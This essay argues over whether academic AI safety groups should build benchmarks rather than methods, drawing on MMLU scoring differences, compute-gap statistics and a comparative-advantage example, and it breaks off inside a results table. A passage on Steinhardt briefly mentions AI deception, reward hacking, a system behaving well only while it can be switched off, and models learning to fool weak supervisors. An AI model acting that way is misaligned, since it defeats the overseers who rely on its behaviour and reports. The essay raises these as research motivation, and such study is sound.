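# Building Evaluations as the Comparative Advantage of Academic AI Safety Research

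## Benchmarks, evaluations and the compute gap between universities and companies

An evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or tends to do. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep these systems from causing serious harm, use evaluations to find out, for example, whether a model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) could help someone build a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold up against a determined user. The most important models to evaluate come from a few companies. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes more computing power than university laboratories have. Some safety researchers conclude that academics should leave new training and safety techniques to others and build the tests that everyone uses to judge the models.

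A research group that spends next year building a test cannot spend that year developing a technique. Building the test is therefore the better choice only if it would do more good than the technique.

### From a question to a score

A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which its makers publish so that anyone can compare systems on it. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, includes an example task from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The task begins "Glucose is transported into the muscle cell" and offers four endings: (A) by transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) by hexokinase, (D) by another family of transporters. The correct answer is A.

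To test a language model on this item, the tester writes a prompt, the text the model receives. In the original version of MMLU, the prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a given subject, followed by five solved examples and the glucose question with its lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The model processes text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Answer:", it assigns some probability to "A", some to the other three letters, and some to tokens that aren't answers.

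The scoring rule turns those probabilities into a mark, and there is more than one way to do it. The team at UC Berkeley that made MMLU compared the four letters only. If "A" has the highest probability of the four, the model gets the point, even if it would have written something else entirely when left to itself. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, required the model to produce the letter, so a model whose likeliest next token is "Zygote" (Hugging Face's example) gets nothing. EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory, had a third rule in the January 2023 version of its testing software. It compared whole answers, letter and wording together. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the software added up

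log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

and took the answer with the largest sum, with the option of dividing by n to correct for length.

A model's score on the benchmark is the share of items it gets right. Hugging Face ran the same models through all three versions:

| Model | Original (compare four letters) | HELM (model writes the letter) | EleutherAI, January 2023 (compare whole answers) |
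|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, beats Falcon-40B comfortably in the first two columns and loses to it in the third. The questions are the same throughout, but the prompts differ by a few words and the scoring rules differ as described. Contributors to EleutherAI's software later rewrote its version to match the original. The scoring rule is still part of a benchmark's definition, because an MMLU score reported without it is hard to compare with other scores.

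A score also needs a baseline, a reference point for judging whether it is high or low. Random guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average, so GPT-NeoX-20B does barely better than chance in two of the three columns. Other common baselines are the scores of a human expert and an older model. When developers, the companies that train frontier models, release a model, they describe their tests of it in a document called a system card. They report benchmark scores there, usually alongside results from tests they designed themselves.

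Benchmarks are only one kind of evaluation. Testers may also hire people to attack a model's safeguards (red-teaming) or run an uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with the model than with an ordinary internet search. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. Here, "evaluation" means the whole testing activity.

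### Evaluations and methods

A method is a technique that changes a system, such as a training procedure, an architecture or a safeguard. The simplest way to tell it from an evaluation is by the result, since an evaluation produces information about a system and leaves the system unchanged. For example, a way of training a model to refuse to write malicious software is a method, while a set of several hundred requests for malicious software, with a rule for counting refusals, is a benchmark.

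The distinction is not always clear. Testers often rework their prompts, or allow a model more reasoning before it answers, to find out what it can do at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes this work, called capability elicitation, as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training to measure them. An elicitation technique can therefore make a model more useful as well as better understood, but it counts as evaluation here because its purpose is measurement. The two kinds of work also depend on each other. For example, a researcher with a new safeguard needs a test to show that it works.

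### Who builds benchmarks

University groups built much of the evaluation work the field uses, including MMLU and HELM. Non-profits are the second large source. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) helped build the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WMDP, which are meant to measure a hazard or a safeguard rather than general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and keeps a widely used database of AI models. EleutherAI mostly contributes software that runs other people's benchmarks.

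Governments began building evaluations later. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models with American AI organisations and writes guidance for other testers. Governments set up the international network in November 2024, and its ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. In July 2026 NIST also began a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Contractors charge a fee to write test items or recruit experts for any of these builders. Developers also build tests for their own models and publish some of these tests.

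"Academic" here covers universities and the non-profits that work with them. Grouping them makes sense for most purposes, because they write papers together and neither trains frontier models, but they differ in ways that matter for benchmarks. A university group consists largely of students who need publications and then leave, whereas a non-profit can hire engineers for years and pay contractors to write benchmark items. However, a tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result at little personal risk, and the staff of a grant-funded non-profit may feel less free to do so. Statistics on who trains models usually count the two separately, so the figures that follow describe only universities unless they say otherwise.

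### How large the compute gap is

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 models that were heavily cited, historically important or record-setting. Among the quarter that used the most compute relative to others of the same period, academic laboratories produced around 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers produced roughly 81%.

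The imbalance was starker among large language and image models. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) that appeared in 2022, companies alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one. The largest self-supervised model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. It ran on Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputers but used less than 1% as much compute as the largest industrial model.

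At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, research groups with industry authors also reported hardware about five times more powerful than that of groups without them. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The number of papers used in this comparison is unclear. The chart's caption mentions 2,333, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519, with compute estimates for 109 models. The finding that industry groups had more powerful hardware is credible, but the factor of five is best treated as a rough figure.

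The imbalance has since grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that draws on Epoch AI's database, counted 95 notable models in 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%). Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations, and one from academia alone.

That 1% is not directly comparable with the earlier series, because Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at the quarter of models that used the most compute, while Stanford HAI counted every notable model, including those that used little compute, where one would expect universities to do better. Epoch AI's hand-picked selection of models may also favour companies. Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded models that qualified only through wide use or prominent deployment, because companies reach large numbers of users more easily. Even so, only a very skewed selection could reduce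 a substantial academic share to one model out of 95.

In one survey, the main gap in computing hardware was between a few researchers with far more than the rest and everyone else, including many people in industry, rather than between companies and universities. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of the 229 who said how many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than a hundred each, and together they held 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. Researchers at large companies reported more hardware than academics did, but the difference was not statistically significant in pairwise comparisons.

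This is more consistent with the other evidence than it first appears. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that some industry teams had resources similar to those of academics, while industry carried out most of the projects that needed a great deal of compute. They name money and engineering among the causes of the gap. Running a large cluster of chips takes dedicated staff, while doctoral research is often the work of one person or a small team. A government grant for hardware would not solve that staffing problem by itself.

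Academics can still do some research on methods despite the compute gap. Lee and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, needs far less hardware than training one from scratch. One example in their paper took about seven minutes on a single GPU. This is possible only if someone has released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying models of that family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In 2025, unrestricted release of weights was still the second most common way to publish a notable model. Academics can test new safeguards on models with released weights, but it is uncertain whether the results carry over to frontier models whose weights are private.

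*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) asked researchers whether academics were "screwed". Most of the six who answered said no. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam pointed to fundamental and exploratory problems. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University recalled that, after Google, academic research on web search fell far behind industry and academics moved on to other subjects. None of the six proposed building benchmarks as the way out. But in reply to another question in the same collection, Lipton described a shift that might favour it, from hundreds of models being tested on one benchmark to each new general-purpose model being tested on hundreds of benchmarks.

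### A forecast against academic evaluation

Besiroglu and colleagues expected the compute gap to shrink universities' role in evaluating and scrutinising models, as well as in building them, which is in tension with the case for academic evaluations. They reasoned that companies have commercial motives to keep their work private, and that outsiders cannot easily test models without access to them.

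Partial evidence comes from 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. About 81% of the all-academic teams had released their code, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few papers (p = 0.035), and releasing code is not the same as opening a model to testing.

Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless thought academics well suited to the job, because academics work independently of the companies and have more reason to publish a model's failings. Their paper mentions reports that Google dismissed one of its researchers over a critical article on large language models. They worried that academics would lack the means to do the job, and recommended third-party audits and "structured access", in which a developer lets outside researchers work with a model under controlled conditions.

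Academics could have a comparative advantage in evaluation, in the economist's sense of giving up least to do it, even if their share of it shrinks. The forecast about academia's share of scrutiny is therefore compatible with the advice about where academics should put their effort. But it casts doubt on a premise the advice depends on, that a group that can't afford to train a frontier model can still test one.

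The record since then is mixed on that point. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how a developer arrived at a result. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95, was an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send text to a model on the company's computers and receive its reply. An API is enough for the glucose question, but it is little help in finding out which part of the training made a model behave as it does.

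Even on a multiple-choice exam, a company's choices about its API can determine how outsiders score its models. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM tested companies' models itself and compared the results with the scores the companies had reported. It could not use the Berkeley team's original scoring rule for every model, because many APIs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not provide token probabilities. Instead, it had each model write out the letter of its answer.

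## Why academics might build evaluations rather than methods

The advice to build evaluations rests on four claims. Methods go out of date when the field changes how it builds systems, while datasets last. A good evaluation turns a vague worry into a problem that many researchers can work on. Evaluations need ideas and expertise more than compute. And measured results persuade people who are unconvinced by theoretical arguments.

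Much of the case comes from people who build benchmarks, who know the work well but also have a stake in it. Dan Hendrycks, who created MMLU with colleagues at Berkeley and now directs CAIS, wrote with Thomas Woodside in 2022 about the durability of datasets. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who also worked on MMLU, has argued for more measurement in general. Neither argument implies that academics should give up methods, and Hendrycks and Woodside wanted many people working on practical safety methods.

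### Whether datasets outlast methods

Hendrycks and Woodside argued that machine learning goes through periodic "tsunamis", in which new technology makes most earlier work obsolete. They wrote that language-processing techniques from before BERT are almost entirely irrelevant, and that many computer-vision techniques from before AlexNet have almost no influence today. AlexNet was the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 turned the field towards deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

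Hendrycks and Woodside asked what someone worried about AI safety could usefully have done in the late 2000s. That person could hardly have invented a technique that would carry over to today's systems, but they could have built a dataset that researchers kept using, or brought more people into safety research, some of whom would have been professors by 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that datasets, research communities and safety culture survive upheavals in AI techniques.

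They also thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was probably due for a tsunami, because large models had not yet transformed it. That might wipe out safety methods designed for older forms of reinforcement learning. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training large language models, so the forecast looks broadly right.

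Colin Raffel, who runs an academic laboratory and used to work at Google, provides further support, though he draws a very different conclusion. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) recalls a study that he and his colleagues published about five years earlier. They tested published improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in a new implementation, and most gave no benefit. Raffel names two exceptions that have proved useful over time: mixture-of-experts, which runs only part of the network on each token, and SwiGLU, a change to the network's activation function.

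An activation function is a small formula inside the network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, x, through the function. A common choice in 2016 was ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Hendrycks suspected that the sharp corner at zero did some harm, and he smoothed it in two ways, called GELU and SiLU:

ReLU(x) = x · 1[x > 0]

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

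SiLU(x) = x · σ(x)

Here 1[x > 0] equals 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For an input of −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives about −0.16 and SiLU gives about −0.27. SwiGLU uses the SiLU formula.

Hendrycks's own work on GELU, an activation function, is a counterexample to the claim about durability. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said that he came across the idea as an undergraduate, in the first week of his first research internship. He believed that GELU and SiLU had become the main activation functions in every cutting-edge Transformer, including GPT, Grok and LLaMA. The GELU paper was still his most cited work at the time of the interview, ahead of MMLU. It appeared in 2016, a year before the Transformer, so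 the method survived the field's move to a new architecture.

Hendrycks answers that researchers in 2016 were still changing the basic building blocks of networks, and that they have since made the easy improvements. He described the attempts to improve on the Transformer's design as a "silent graveyard" and said he would generally bet against such research. He was more hopeful about new training objectives and new kinds of training data. These are also methods, so his answer applies only to network design.

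Older cases point the same way as GELU. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect methods whose importance became clear only later:

- Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network for processing sequences, in 1997. It gathered citations slowly for about a decade while most researchers preferred another technique, and it later powered widely used voice assistants.
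- Attention, which lets a network weigh up different parts of its input, came out of research on machine translation. It became the core of the Transformer, and DeepMind later adapted the design for AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins.
- U-Net was a 2015 network for marking out regions in biomedical images. Researchers later reused it as the backbone of diffusion models, which generate pictures.

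None of these is a safety method, and the last two ended up in systems that their inventors weren't trying to build. They suggest a narrower durability claim, that complete systems go out of date quickly but a component that fits into later systems can last as long as a dataset.

However, a research group can't estimate its odds of success from a list of successes. Raffel's study is a better guide because it started from published improvements rather than known winners, and most of them didn't work in someone else's code. But it didn't measure whether anyone still uses a change ten years later.

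Not all datasets last either. Wei's *Successful language model evals* gives the examples of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. Models reached high scores on them so fast that it became hard to show large gains, and people stopped using them. Hendrycks and Woodside's own account of progress includes SQuAD, a question-answering test on which scores rose quickly until 2019 and then levelled off. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was still driving computer vision research when they wrote, but it is one of the most successful datasets ever made. Comparing it with a typical method is therefore misleading, just as it would be to compare GELU with a typical benchmark.

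The most successful methods are cited more than the most successful benchmarks. *The Second Half*, an essay on the direction of AI research, notes that ImageNet has less than a third of the citations of AlexNet. The original Transformer paper has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main translation benchmark has about 1,300. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in influence, because researchers who use a famous design cite it for years but stop mentioning the test that first showed its worth. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that lasting influence comes mainly from datasets.

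Most papers have little influence, whether they present evaluations or methods. Hendrycks and Woodside looked at papers that a dozen leading conferences published in 2016 and found that the top 1% had received 52.7% of the citations, while the bottom half had received 2.8%. A group choosing its next project therefore needs to know how likely each kind of work is to produce an influential paper, and it can learn little about that from the famous cases.

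### How a test steers other people's research

A single group's benchmark could matter far more than the group's technical work if it changes what hundreds of other people do. *Evaluation for Change* (2022) describes how an evaluation does this by making the desired behaviour concrete, which gives model designers an objective and lets a research community coordinate on it. This succeeds only if other researchers decide that the evaluation deserves priority over their existing work.

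For example, people may trust an AI system when they shouldn't. As it stands, this is a worry and not a research problem. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, connect it to calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the occasions on which it gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70%. More generally, for every level of confidence p,

P(the model is right | its stated confidence is p) = p

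Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, and 55 of them happen. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that confidence level. Averaging the gaps over all confidence levels, with more weight on those the model uses most, gives a single measure of calibration error. Anyone with a new training technique can try to lower that number, whatever they think about how dangerous AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the greater challenge is to keep a model calibrated on data unlike its training data, which would need its own test.

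They also repeatedly ask for new benchmarks and test environments for other worries. One worry is rare events. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Another worry is systems that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight but books one to the wrong city.

Hendrycks and Woodside compared a good research problem to a wind tunnel. A cycling team can test a bicycle there more easily than on the road, and the results carry over because the tunnel resembles the road in the respects that matter. They thought some of the toy grid worlds in which researchers test learning systems were simplified too far.

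Once a suitable problem exists, competition drives much of the progress on it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. A common score lets them compare very different techniques directly and detect small improvements, which can add up to large ones over several years.

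This also has a social purpose. Hendrycks said he and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for ordinary machine-learning researchers. He thought safety needed thousands of people and should eventually occupy more than a third of the field. He hoped to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige, which he expected to work better than philosophical arguments about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The paper avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly leaves the risk of human extinction implicit. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

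I find no gap in this mechanism as a description of how benchmarks work when they succeed.

It is unclear how often benchmarks succeed in steering research. Wei warns that a researcher who disagrees with the grading of a single answer may dismiss the whole test, so even small errors can drive researchers away from a benchmark. A benchmark also needs people trying to do well on it. If every academic safety group built benchmarks, fewer would be left to work on the problems those benchmarks define, and each new one would steer less research than the last.

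### What a university group can afford

Writing test questions doesn't require a cluster of chips, and running a model on the questions takes far less computation than training it. The builder mainly needs an idea of what to ask and enough expertise to know the right answer. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that academics have a strong incentive to work where ideas lead to improvements, and that in language processing a larger share of progress comes from using more compute and data. A good idea can still make a large difference in designing a test.

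But the group's test should be compared with the method it would otherwise have developed, not with training a frontier model, which it was never going to do. That method may also take little time or compute. An intern found GELU in a week, and the fine-tuning run that Lee and colleagues described took minutes on one GPU. Low compute needs explain why academics can build evaluations, but they don't show that academics should prefer them to methods.

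Some tests also cost much more than others. *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's guide for benchmark builders, advises against relying on human judges to score models. Human feedback is expensive, and academics need approval from an ethics board to collect it. The guide also treats the need for human judges as a sign that the builder hasn't yet worked out what good performance is.

In *What Should Academic NLP Researchers Focus on?*, Ehud Reiter (2023) thinks academics should run rigorous evaluations that are closer to clinical trials or careful psychological experiments. He doubts that automatic text-similarity scores or quick ratings from online workers are good enough. If he is right, the most valuable evaluations are among the most expensive, and small university groups lose part of their supposed advantage. Actual costs vary widely between benchmarks.

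### Measurement as a way to persuade sceptics

Steinhardt made his case while writing a call for grant proposals for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He thought research on measuring future risks from AI could use $10 million or more. He argued that few people want to build harmful AI, but nobody yet knows how large the risks are or what form they will take. Measuring the risks would make it easier to find money and people to reduce them. If some companies or governments don't care about the harm, published measurements would put political pressure on them.

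Many machine-learning researchers regarded certain risks as speculative, such as deception by AI systems or extreme reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Steinhardt disagreed but doubted that better conceptual arguments would change their minds. He thought they were more likely to be persuaded by concrete examples of the behaviour and evidence that it increases as models become more capable.

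In a 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt compared this to climate change. Heat waves and fires eventually made the problem plain to many people, but it would have been better to act sooner. Subtler measurements gave an earlier warning, and he thought they had also prepared people to accept the extreme weather as convincing evidence when it came.

One difficulty is that the worst failures may give no warning. A system could behave well while people can switch it off, and badly afterwards. Steinhardt replied that researchers can study similar situations now, for example by testing whether a model learns to fool weak supervisors, such as online workers with little time to check its answers. Measurements can also reveal that a reassuring trend is unreliable. He cited experiments in which learning systems abruptly began to exploit errors in their reward,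 and noted that by December 2005, before the financial crisis of 2008, American subprime mortgages only six months old had unusually high rates of late payment.

The mortgage example only partly supports Steinhardt's argument, because the figures existed but didn't prevent the crisis. The climate comparison has a similar weakness, since scepticism persisted for years despite the measurements. Both suggest that data can inform people who are willing to look at it without persuading those who have reasons not to look. Steinhardt acknowledges that measurement is no panacea.

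His argument also supports measurement beyond benchmarks. In the same interview he called test accuracy "a very limited metric", and he warned elsewhere that measurement involves more than datasets and that datasets have uses other than ranking models. Researchers who weren't trying to set a record used small artificial datasets to discover "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns to generalise correctly after a long period of training. He also compared testing a model's answers to studying an animal only through its behaviour. Researchers can also look inside a network, trace the influence of particular training data, or combine parts of different networks and see what changes.

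A group that accepts his argument might spend its year on one revealing experiment instead of a benchmark, though it could study the internals of only models with public weights.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

Even if all four claims were true, developers might still be better than universities at building tests, because they have more engineers, more money and full access to their own models. But comparative advantage depends on how much other work each group gives up to build a test, so a university group can have it in evaluation without being better than developers at anything.

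Take a developer that can produce either 20 methods or 10 evaluations in a year, or any mixture in proportion, and a university group that can produce either 1 method or 2 evaluations. These numbers are invented, as are those for a group that is weaker at evaluation:

| Producer | Methods in a year | Or evaluations in a year | Methods given up for each evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 10 | 2 |
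| University group | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| University group, weaker at evaluation | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The developer is better at both kinds of work. Suppose it divides its year equally and produces 10 methods and 5 evaluations, while the university group produces 1 method, for a total of 11 methods and 5 evaluations. Now suppose the group switches and produces 2 evaluations instead. The developer needs to make only 3 to keep the total at 5, which takes 30% of its year, and it can use the other 70% to produce 14 methods. Together they produce the same number of evaluations as before and three more methods.

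The conclusion reverses for the weaker group. If that group switches to evaluation, it produces a quarter of an evaluation, and the developer still has to make the other 4.75. The developer then has time for only 10.5 methods, so the total number of methods falls from 11 to 10.5. The dividing line is half an evaluation a year, and only groups that can produce more than that should switch.

All of this assumes that an evaluation is equally useful whoever makes it. Outsiders may trust a university's test more because the university has nothing to sell, or a developer's test may reveal more because its staff can see inside the model. The example also assumes that the developer responds by moving its own staff from tests to methods. If it doesn't, there is no exchange to gain from, and the group need only ask whether 2 more evaluations would do more good than 1 more method.

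Methods aren't interchangeable either. Suppose only one academic method in four works outside the laboratory that made it. The weaker group then gives up one working method per evaluation instead of four. The developer gives up two, so the group should make evaluations after all. But if other researchers adopt only one in four of the group's evaluations, it gives up four working methods per adopted evaluation and should return to methods. The choice depends heavily on these two success rates. Raffel's study gives a rough idea of the rate for one kind of method, and a good estimate for benchmarks would be just as important.

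### Giving academics the opposite job

The same economic idea has led others to the opposite advice. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for AI safety to become a respected academic field. It proposed that the existing safety community, which then relied partly on independent researchers and small non-profits, define concrete subproblems for established academics to work on. In one commenter's summary, the safety community has a comparative advantage in stating the right problem and academics have one in solving problems already defined, so the community should create the ImageNet of alignment and leave its AlexNet to academics.

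Another commenter doubted that academics were especially good at solving well-defined problems, arguing that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a network's internal parts do) had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The first commenter replied that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools for explaining a model's individual predictions. These examples show that both universities and companies can solve such problems, but they don't show which of them gives up less other work to do so.

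The history behind the slogan favours neither side, because university researchers built ImageNet and a University of Toronto team built AlexNet. In 2012 academics could build both benchmarks and methods at the highest level. The compute gap has since made it much harder for them to produce another AlexNet, but has had less effect on their ability to produce another ImageNet. This favours academics building evaluations for problems that only frontier-scale training can solve. For problems that a researcher can tackle by fine-tuning a public model, the forum's division of labour is still plausible.

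The disagreement is also partly about who counts as an academic. CAIS counts as academic here but would belong to the safety community in the forum exchange. If CAIS defines a test and doctoral students then develop methods that do well on it, both descriptions fit. A university group working alone still has to choose between building evaluations and developing methods.

Other participants questioned whether anyone could set good problems yet. One argued that the need to publish pushes academics towards subproblems they can finish quickly and away from the hardest parts of alignment. Another thought that simplifying the problem usefully might be the hardest part, and that oversimplified versions would mislead people into thinking alignment was easier than it is. The author replied that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail, and that some oversimplification would be better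 than the current inability to measure progress. If the sceptics are right, building a good safety benchmark takes rare insight, and it would not be an easy alternative for groups that can't train large models.

### Methods for people outside the frontier companies

Raffel objects to the standard people use when they call academic methods useless. Students come to him in despair after someone in industry tells them that academic research is irrelevant. He accepts that methods often stop helping at larger scales or in another team's code. But he argues that most researchers and practitioners work at fairly small scales, so a method that reliably helps there is useful to many people, as is one that achieves the same performance at lower cost. He adds that small budgets can force researchers to be creative, and that some of the resulting methods work at scale.

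He also rejects the idea that research is useful only when companies can use it. One of his lab's programmes aimed to let decentralised communities build powerful models together, without a large company in charge. More recently he has wanted to work on the risks of AI, and he describes this work as often directly opposed to what industry wants.

If a method's benefits include those to small laboratories, hospitals or volunteers, then the example above undervalues academic methods by counting only those that developers adopt. This objection is weaker for safety research specifically on frontier models. If the danger comes from the most capable systems, a safeguard that works only on small ones doesn't remove it, however many people find it useful.

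Reiter's advice lies between the two camps. He wants academics to explore questions that companies ignore because they offer no quick profit, and to provide impartial assessments, which companies have a conflict of interest in making. For example, one of his students was studying an app that gives drivers in Nigeria feedback on their driving. Road deaths per person there are almost ten times the British rate, but the app's commercial prospects are poor. Reiter dismisses "leaderboard" papers, in which a small change to an obsolete model leads to a slightly better score on an artificial task. *Domain-specific LMs* likewise urges academics to turn from general-purpose leaderboards to models for specialised fields, and to both develop and evaluate them. For a group with deep knowledge of a field such as medicine or law, dividing the work into evaluations and methods may be a mistake, because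 both draw on the same expertise.

### Ideas whose value shows late

Lotfi and colleagues criticize steering itself. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. For instance, bones that were once part of the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. People can find new uses for ideas in the same way, but only if someone keeps working on those ideas in the meantime. When a whole field judges research by benchmark scores, researchers struggle to get funding, publications and students for ideas that don't yet raise a score. Lotfi and colleagues call the resulting loss an exaptation tax.

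Their most striking example is backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in a neural network to reduce the network's error. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied related ideas to neural networks in 1974, while working on political forecasting. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986. AI researchers in 1970 couldn't have built a benchmark for what they needed, because they didn't know they needed it.

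Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worse for safety than for general ability. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed in advance, but people disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned, interpretable or safe, and have to settle the criteria by deliberation. Decades of experience also gave researchers some confidence that higher scores on tests of general ability meant real progress, and no such record exists for refusal rates or measures of bias. A popular safety benchmark could therefore quickly send many researchers in the wrong direction, and it could do more damage the more effectively it guided their work.

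They also cite an analysis of 65 million papers and patents, which found that small teams more often disrupt existing lines of work while large teams more often develop them. University groups are usually small, so if the pattern holds in AI safety, their comparative advantage may lie in unusual methods that a developer would never try.

The evidence for the tax is incomplete because every idea on the list eventually succeeded, and nobody can count the ideas that researchers abandoned because of benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. Several of their cases also look more like delayed successes than lost ideas. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in the 1990s, but the approach won on the benchmarks only once there was enough data and computing power.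 The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic images, did not claim to beat existing techniques. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it.

Lotfi and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring, but they also want conferences to judge papers by several standards in parallel, funders to support exploratory work for longer, and more people to study whether benchmarks measure what matters. The last of these is evaluation research that academics could do without building another leaderboard.

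Their objection also applies to some safety benchmarks more than others. Whether a model can break into a computer has a factual answer, much like whether a photograph contains a bird, but whether its behaviour accords with human values does not. An academic group can therefore build a test of hacking ability with some confidence that the scores will mean something. Instead of building a test of values, the group may do better to spend a year on an unfashionable method, or on working out what such a test should measure.

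## What a benchmark costs to build and run

To build a benchmark, a group has to choose a property to measure, turn it into tasks, collect and check the items, set the scoring rule, run existing models to get baselines, publish the code, and maintain the benchmark for as long as people use it. The cost depends mainly on who has to write the items and how much computation a model needs to answer one. MMLU was cheap on both counts, but some newer benchmarks need professors to write the questions, and others need hundreds of dollars of computing per attempt at a problem.

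### MMLU from idea to release

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) addressed the lack of a broad measure of language models' specialised knowledge. The models had by then trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but the popular benchmarks tested only linguistic skill or common sense that almost every child has.

In its guide for benchmark builders, the Center for AI Safety treats turning a vague idea into something measurable as the hardest part of the job, and describes generating the data afterwards as "mostly grunt work". To develop the idea, it recommends first doing research in the field, listening to how people there talk about the problem, and keeping several half-formed ideas in mind in case a technical advance makes one feasible.

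Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 multiple-choice questions in MMLU by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The team set aside five questions per subject as worked examples for the prompt and 1,540 for choosing settings, which left 14,079 for the test, with at least 100 in every subject.

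The team saved money by using questions that other people had already written and answered, which is usually the expensive part of building a benchmark. But a fair number of those answers later turned out to be wrong.

Scoring cost almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing the text that models write freely, but thought it too hard to evaluate and had no standard measure for it. They chose multiple choice instead, which a computer can mark. They then ran several existing models and collected two human reference points:

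| Who or what took the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| GPT-3, three smaller versions | 24.9 to 26.0 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 32.4 |
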